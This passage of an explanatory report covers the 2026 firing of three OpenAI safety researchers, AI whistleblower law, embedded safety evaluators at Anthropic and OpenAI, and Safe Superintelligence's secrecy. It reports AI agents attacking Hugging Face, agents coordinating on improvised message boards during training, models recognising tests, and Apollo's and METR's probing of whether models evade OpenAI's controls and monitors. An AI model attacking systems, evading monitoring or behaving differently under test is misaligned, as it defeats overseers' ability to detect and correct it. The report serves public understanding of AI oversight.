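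OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. On October 1 it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement on October 9 it said a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

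The day before, the researchers had published their letter to three groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of The Information's article about Astra and said the leak had harmed their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. They also said they had never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow the ones in place at the time.

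Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, so he was often in contact with people outside OpenAI. According to Korbak and colleagues, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

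Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The letter says her messages and the executive's arrived in the same inbox, with nothing to show whose they were. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

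Rumors also spread at OpenAI about a confidential memo for the board that someone had shared. The researchers say nobody asked them about it, so they had no chance to respond.

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke, or whether it accuses all of them of the same thing, so outsiders cannot check the accusation. It may have good reasons for withholding these details, since employers often avoid discussing dismissals in public and the details might reveal the secrets it wants to protect.

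The researchers' account is much more specific and mentions managers, executives and IT staff who could contradict it, which counts in its favor. But they are describing their own conduct, and their claim that Korbak tried to follow changing rules leaves open whether he broke one. OpenAI's supporters can also point out that the company invited METR in, welcomed it back twice, and promised independent evaluators ongoing access in September. OpenAI would be unlikely to have done this if it simply wanted to keep evaluators away, but it might still have objected to an employee telling them more than it had planned to.

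### A security breach or a safety disclosure

The same act can fit both descriptions. Suppose an employee tells an invited evaluator that the company's sample of records leaves out some of the worst cases, and shows them an internal chart to prove it. The company would see an unauthorized disclosure of confidential material, while the employee would see an investigation that would otherwise have reached the wrong conclusion. Both could be right, because whether the company's rules allowed the employee to share the chart is a separate question from whether the evaluator needed it.

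The employer has a serious argument for deciding itself what to share. An employee who removes the sensitive parts of a document, as Balesni says he did, may not know which remaining details would help a competitor who already has related information. The Air Force made the same argument about waste at Groom Lake. OpenAI had also agreed with METR on what it would share and what METR could publish. If staff informally pass on extra material, the company can no longer be sure those terms protect it, and it may offer the next evaluator less.

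But evaluators who can hear only from people the company approves, on subjects it approves, will find it hard to discover a problem that management has missed or wants to hide. METR spotted the gaps in its first set of transcripts itself, but an investigator won't always be able to see what is missing. Joel Brenner got around a similar difficulty at the NSA by copying the surveillance authorizations against orders, though a researcher at a company has much less protection than an inspector general.

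Whether a leak was reckless or justified depends partly on what the employee disclosed, since model weights or a valuable training method are very different from evidence that a model misbehaved. It also depends on whether the recipient had already promised confidentiality, whether the employee had told a manager, and whether anyone had written the rule down beforehand. OpenAI could show evidence on all these points to someone independent without publishing it. The board's Safety and Security Committee might be suitable, but only if its members had no part in the dismissals and would be willing to say that management had made a mistake.

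Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would also help the company by making a real violation easier to prove. In the meantime, the dismissals could do damage even if they were justified, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are still safe. The easiest course for them is to stop talking to evaluators at all.

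### What protection AI whistleblowers have

American law did little for AI whistleblowers when their concerns first became prominent. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, which put nearly $2 million in shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements were silencing them. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or another violation, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

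California addressed part of this in 2025 with SB 53, a law on frontier AI. Its strongest protection is for "covered employees", whom the law defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the text on FindLaw. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. A covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety may report it, even if the company has broken no law.

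The danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, though, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The law includes cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, and systems that evade their developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face was an event of this kind but, as far as anyone has reported, far too small to meet the threshold. An employee could still argue that it was a warning of something worse, because the law covers future risk as well as past harm.

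Other employees get weaker protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that anyone working under a California employment contract can report a violation of SB 53 itself. Only covered employees can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear who counts as one. Early drafts also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The final version left them out, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on a secret project could therefore have less protection than a safety specialist who never hears about the project.

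The law also limits who may receive a report about danger. FindLaw lists the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to any of them or use a contract to prevent such reports.

A company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Employees can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). Companies such as OpenAI must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously and update them monthly on the investigation. Officers and directors get a quarterly summary, except for anyone accused in the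 report. This last rule would have been useful in several of the military programs, where people did not pass on bad news that embarrassed them.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment had not been adopted by late August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, so the prospects for binding rules were poor.

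Grassley's proposal is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees. It would also stop companies from making workers agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration, where the evidence stays out of public view. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal but say it leaves gaps.

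Under either law, it would still be difficult to prove why someone lost their job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A whistleblower usually needs internal records to show that an employer's stated reason is false, and those records can be hard to get from a secretive company.

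### Would the law cover a conversation with METR?

SB 53 would probably not protect an employee for telling METR about a danger. METR is a private organization, not a federal authority or the attorney general, and its investigators are not OpenAI employees with the authority to fix a problem. It makes no legal difference that OpenAI invited them or that they understood the incident better than most officials would. A confidentiality agreement could therefore still forbid an employee from telling an evaluator about a danger, even though it could not stop the employee from telling the attorney general.

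The federal proposal would protect reports made inside or outside the company, but the outside recipients it covers appear to be government bodies. A lawyer might argue that an evaluator the company brought in to investigate should count as part of its internal process. That would be harder to argue for METR, which took no payment so that it would not be working for OpenAI.

The three researchers might have a better case over what they said inside the company. All of them worked on safety, so they could plausibly count as covered employees under SB 53. If Balesni, for example, warned his managers about a catastrophic danger and could show that OpenAI dismissed him because of the warning, the law could apply. In their letter, the researchers do not mention the law or say that they intend to sue.

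An employee who wants clear legal protection therefore has to report to management or the government. Reporting to the government is much more hostile than answering an evaluator's question, and an official may need weeks to understand what the evaluator would grasp in an afternoon. A developer could offer protection of its own by promising in writing not to punish staff who give safety information to evaluators it has approved.

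## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

By the time the three dismissals became public, the leading AI companies had already promised outside safety researchers much more access. They planned to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. METR's August investigation at OpenAI began after an attack and covered only agreed questions, whereas an embedded team can stay for months and may notice a problem before it causes an accident.

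Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because the behavior arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). They also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every internal use of a model. Some models can recognize a test, so good behavior in one may be weak evidence of how they behave otherwise.

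### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators were to be the first step toward a slowdown. Close competitors are unlikely to slow down just because their rivals promise to, but an evaluator inside each company could check whether it had slowed down.

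On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the industry's calls for embedding.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is much weaker than Altman's, since a company could partner with an auditor and show it very little. When OpenAI announced its own evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI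 has plausibly kept the Accord's promise but not Altman's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

### METR's access at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

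Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can make METR remove sensitive information. The categories of information it can have removed are defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers that Anthropic had something removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

These terms are better than the previous ones, which still applied to a review that METR published five days after the announcement. The review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), explains that Anthropic could have blocked it or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models, so they had little chance of noticing anything the report left out.

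Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because criminals could misuse it, and some because it is commercially valuable, such as how much computing power the company has and how it trains its models. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

The company has compared its evaluators to the bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Both have daily access, but the evaluators lack the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The inspectors at American nuclear weapons sites cannot give orders either, but Congress gave them a right to be there.

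Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture's role is paid, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest $1 billion. Accenture therefore has a stronger reason than METR has to avoid offending Anthropic. METR takes no money from Anthropic for its assessments. It can afford not to, having raised commitments that it puts at about $71 million in the six months to August.

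### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first major findings from inside Anthropic, on whether AI was speeding up the company's research, on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Most of the work therefore came before the October announcement. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

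METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. The main evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

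Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the removed information was confidential and could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, because an assessment of whether AI progress is becoming dangerously fast should not help competitors go faster. But the information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced what it removed.

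METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what was left out. They still have to trust METR's judgment on the hardest questions. METR acknowledged that much of the undisclosed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what it meant.

A second review shows what an outsider can learn from private documents. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's best estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but that it said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a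 speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

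NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the findings raised concern about AI systems that could build even more powerful systems by themselves, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. In early December Anthropic delayed its next major training run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The company has not said that METR's findings prompted either step. Evaluators could use the 14 days to examine a model before the company starts relying on it.

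### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices, and no law required OpenAI to invite them. But each has a much narrower assignment than METR has at Anthropic.

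| Evaluator | What it may examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic decides which information is too sensitive to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Apollo needs OpenAI's agreement to interview staff and, usually, to publish what they tell it |
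| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past training and testing | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one large training run | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

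Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company, for example by evading its controls. It is testing four claims: that training did not reward such behavior, that tough tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect a model reasoning about it.

Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December. Its staff are examining how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, including those of at least one unreleased model. They can also ask for more access, and Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

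METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR chooses for itself what to look for and can test versions of the model saved at different stages of training. The run is a sensible place to start, because agents had been using improvised message boards during training for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

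OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring. In October METR published the results of the first such test, in which one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every run for its most capable models. This change is the best evidence so far that outsiders working inside an AI company can get something fixed.

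Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and they will publish some of what they learn. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. That matters less for a company helping OpenAI's engineers than for one whose assessments the public relies on.

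### Money, disputes and the power to stop work

Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supports it by supplying computing power, equipment and workspace. A nonprofit would struggle to test frontier models without free computing. Dependence on access is a more serious problem than dependence on money, because an evaluator that offends OpenAI can look for another donor, but only OpenAI can let it examine OpenAI's models.

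OpenAI also vets the people Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could use such checks to exclude a persistent critic, as project leaders did in some secret government programs.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also approach the committee directly if the other steps are not enough. The committee will receive all of Transluce's findings, unredacted. This is one of the best features of the arrangement, because findings that embarrass managers can reach the board without passing through them.

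No embedded evaluator at either company is known to have stop authority. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company (and, in Transluce's case, the committee) and eventually publish as much as the agreement allows. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers commonly accept such delays because announcing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But if a model is already misbehaving inside the company, delay mostly benefits the company.

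### OpenAI's attestation rule

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was off for a week during training. Apollo could check the monitoring records and, if they showed the gap, report it without relying on the engineer. If the records were outside its assignment, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the gap, or explain that the engineer was mistaken and a second program had been running all along. If OpenAI refused to attest to anything, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

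The rule has some advantages. Employees can be wrong, especially about other teams' work, and they may talk more freely if they know their casual remarks won't be published. A formal statement is also more useful than a casual remark, because a company risks much more by lying in writing. The Navy's submarine inspectors insist on signed records for a similar reason.

The disadvantage is that the rule gives OpenAI the most control over information that only its employees can supply. Records show what a system did, but often only a person can report that a manager ignored a warning or that a test was designed to be easy. A company would be most reluctant to attest to facts like these.

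Apollo Research's main protection is its right to describe the conditions and limits of its own work, which it calls "meta-transparency". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A company that asks for too many removals will therefore look as if it is hiding something, but readers will not know what, and they may not be able to tell a dangerous secret from an ordinary commercial one.

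### The critics and the companies' replies

According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said OpenAI's evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

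Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. She said employees are useful because "They tell you what you're missing." An evaluator with access could learn about a strange result by reading employees' arguments about it, without already knowing to look for it.

The evaluators make some of the same criticisms. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo said the terms of its pilot did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and later complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work further. According to EconoTimes, Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI had reduced the job to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale fear that Apollo will be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo's right to describe its limits still has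 some value, since Apollo was able to make this dispute public during the pilot.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said evaluators were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that OpenAI's researchers use.

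The industry has not agreed on any standards, but proposals existed. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and Transluce is using the group's AEF-1 standard to document its pilot. A gradual start is still reasonable, because neither side has much experience of this work and a company that starts with a small project can fix its procedures before it opens up more of its systems. OpenAI has told Transluce to expect broader access in early 2027, so it should be clearer by then whether the company meant the pilots as a beginning.

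The companies' strongest argument is security. Evaluators could leak information, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a large AI company. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. In the second, attackers systematically probed its public computer systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

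This is a good reason to make evaluators work on company premises and equipment, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It is a weaker reason to keep them off Slack, since they could read it on company computers. An evaluator could still remember a secret and repeat it elsewhere, but so could any employee who uses Slack.

### Would an evaluator learn of a hidden project?

OpenAI has hidden projects from most of its own staff, so even Altman's original promise might not have been enough. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access would know no more about a secret project than that employee. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions are stricter, requiring the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. But this helps only if the company has told those staff about the project. In the NSA's warrantless surveillance program, the White House did not clear even the supervisor of the lawyer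 who approved it.

Computing records might reveal a secret project. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialized chips, which are difficult to hide from someone who can see the company's accounts. An evaluator could add up the computing power used by every known project, compare the total with what the company owns or rents, and ask the company to explain any large gap. METR studied data on training compute and staff numbers at Anthropic, but to measure the pace of research, not to search for hidden work.

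This method would miss a small project, and a company could record a secret one under an innocent name. The method also requires a view of the whole company, which none of OpenAI's evaluators has. Their assignments cover particular models, tests and training runs, so they could do their work well without coming across a project elsewhere in the company.

A worried employee is a more likely source. At OpenAI, however, an evaluator approached by that employee might have to tell the company about the contact. Few people would take that risk after the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who says he was fired for talking to METR. Slack might also contain hints, such as a colleague no longer answering questions about their work, but the evaluators cannot read it.

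Publishing the discovery would be difficult too. Apollo could not report what the employee had said unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would presumably include all of a secret project's models. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was also used only internally. Transluce could still tell the Safety and Security Committee, but its members might not have known about the project either.

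Anthropic's terms are more promising, because METR has wider access and the company cannot veto its findings. But Anthropic decides what is commercially sensitive, and if METR discovered a secret project, Anthropic could argue that the project's existence qualified. METR could then say only that something important had been left out.

### Proposed standards

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the NSA. They want each company to embed several independent organizations with different expertise. These evaluators would have no other significant business with the company, and their pay would not depend on what they find. They would be able to talk privately with relevant staff and communicate directly with the board.

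The letter's signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, security, customers' information, personal privacy and public safety, but only through a process with a time limit. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is looser because it lets OpenAI ask for the removal of any non-public information, and its access rules fall well short of the letter's. Anthropic comes closer on access, but it removed most of METR's best evidence, which shows how much a company can withhold even under relatively good terms.

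The letter also calls for protecting evaluators who reach unwelcome conclusions from companies that retaliate with lawsuits or by cutting off funds. This protection would not cover employees who help the evaluators, which is a serious gap given the dismissals at OpenAI.

Miles Brundage, one of the signatories, runs an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a limited audit of a particular system over a fixed period to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. All of OpenAI's pilots seem to belong near the bottom of this scale, since they are brief or narrow and depend on OpenAI's cooperation. Companies can describe very different arrangements as "embedded evaluation", and a common scale would help the public tell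 them apart.

Evaluators with access also need sound, consistent methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that results are hard to compare when each group tests differently. Results also depend on the software around a model, since a weaker model with better tools can outperform a stronger one.

Evaluators disagree about what they should produce. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can confirm or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in August, argues that this is premature because the companies' current claims are too vague to verify and don't cover all the important questions (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She would rather have evaluators investigate freely and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risks and the evaluators.

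Apollo's method can work when a claim is precise. For example, a single transcript could disprove the claim that no OpenAI model has tried to subvert the company during internal use. Confirming the claim would take records of nearly all internal use, which is far more than "one part of one model's training". The method also does not cover dangers that nobody has made a claim about, including any in a project the evaluator has never heard of. Cotra's approach is more likely to find such dangers, but it depends on companies allowing evaluators to publish what they find. Six weeks after she argued for it, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

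## Safe Superintelligence Inc. and what the law asks of a small secret laboratory

OpenAI keeps some projects secret, but outsiders can at least test its well-known products. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has no products, and almost everything it does is secret. No outside safety evaluator is publicly known to have examined its work. The public therefore depends on what SSI chooses to reveal and what it is legally required to report.

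### One goal and no products

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board members who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, but he regretted it within days and left the company the following May, as Hetzner reported in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024). He had also helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company disbanded after he left. Gross moved to Meta in 2025, and Sutskever now runs SSI.

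SSI had just over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv in August 2026, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026). It is about as small as the teams Kelly Johnson wanted at Lockheed, but it has far more money. It raised $1 billion in 2024 at a $5 billion valuation. By February 2025 investors were discussing a valuation of more than $30 billion, although the company had no revenue, according to *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025).

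Reports vary widely on how much Safe Superintelligence has raised. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion, while CTech's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* says more than $3 billion and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* says about $2 billion. The highest figure probably includes the chipmaker Nvidia's July 2026 investment, which Bloomberg reported as $5 billion, according to Verdict.

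SSI's only planned product is a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. In its founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, the company promises to improve its AI's abilities as quickly as it can while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". By "safe", Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", not the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*.

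The founders argue that having no products protects safety. A company with customers has to meet release dates and match its competitors' features, and its managers may cut testing short to do so. SSI says its business model insulates "safety, security, and progress" from short-term commercial pressure. Naval Reactors had a similar advantage, since its engineers could ask for more time. A model that nobody outside the company can use also can't help a stranger build a weapon, unless someone steals it.

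But commercial pressure is only one reason people take risks. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin were under no commercial pressure, and both died doing experiments that the laboratory could have made safer. SSI's researchers presumably want to be first, and their statement commits them to moving as fast as they can. Investors can also lose patience, and Globes reports an estimate that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. By law, a director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, but SSI has published nothing that explains what would protect its safety work if its investors or its chief executive changed their minds.

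Avoiding products also has a drawback for safety. Customers and outside researchers find faults that developers miss, and a company that releases a series of weaker models can learn from them before it builds a dangerous one. Sutskever seems to have accepted part of this argument. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, he acknowledged in November 2025 that even a direct route to superintelligence would probably involve releasing it gradually.

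### Nvidia's look at the research

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia and SSI announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia had invested after getting "rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to their joint press release (Nvidia, 2026). SSI expected the money and access to Nvidia's newest computing systems to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Levy described deep learning as what happens when a small, skilled team "operates a big computer".

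Nvidia is separate from SSI and probably employs people who could understand the research. But it visited SSI to inspect it as an investor, and neither company has published any findings about safety. Nvidia had already invested in SSI, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, and it also makes money when AI companies buy its chips. It therefore had good reasons to check whether the research worked and weaker reasons to look for a danger that would justify stopping it.

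The visit does show that SSI can let an outsider see its research when it wants something in return. If SSI could agree on terms that protected its secrets with a company that works with all its main competitors, it could probably do the same with a safety evaluator.

A month later, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company intended to launch its first model by early the following week, according to Globes. Despite more rumors in October, SSI had still released no model, product, paper or demonstration by November 14, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch is a forecasting site and not an ideal source, but the first model from a $32 billion company would have been major news, and no release is publicly known since then.

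Little is known about the research. Sutskever said it concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder. Globes reported speculation that SSI's model can change its own weights while it reads, so that it keeps learning after its initial training. If so, safety testing would become harder, because a model might behave differently after passing a test. Some of the experts Globes cites think such a model would be safer, but they give outsiders no evidence to check.

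### What is known about safety at SSI

SSI has said that it works on safety and capabilities together, as technical problems. Its founding statement does not say who reviews an experiment or whether anyone except Sutskever can stop one. It names no outside assessors and does not explain how the company protects its weights or vets its staff.

SSI may still have these safeguards. A company that publishes nothing about its research would probably not publish its security plans either, and some secrecy about security is sensible. SSI may have a demanding internal safety review, and it may have shown its work to outside specialists under confidentiality agreements. In a team of 50, most people could know what the others are doing, which would make hazards easier to notice than they were at Oak Ridge. But a careless laboratory could look the same from outside.

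### Who counts as a frontier developer

American developers promised to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord, but that promise binds only the companies that made it. Three laws could apply to a company that made no promise. The first test in each is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
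|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | None |
| What triggers the first duties | Starting to train the model | Starting to train the model, if some of the work is in New York | Usually release in the EU, though a company planning a release may have to notify regulators earlier |
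| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

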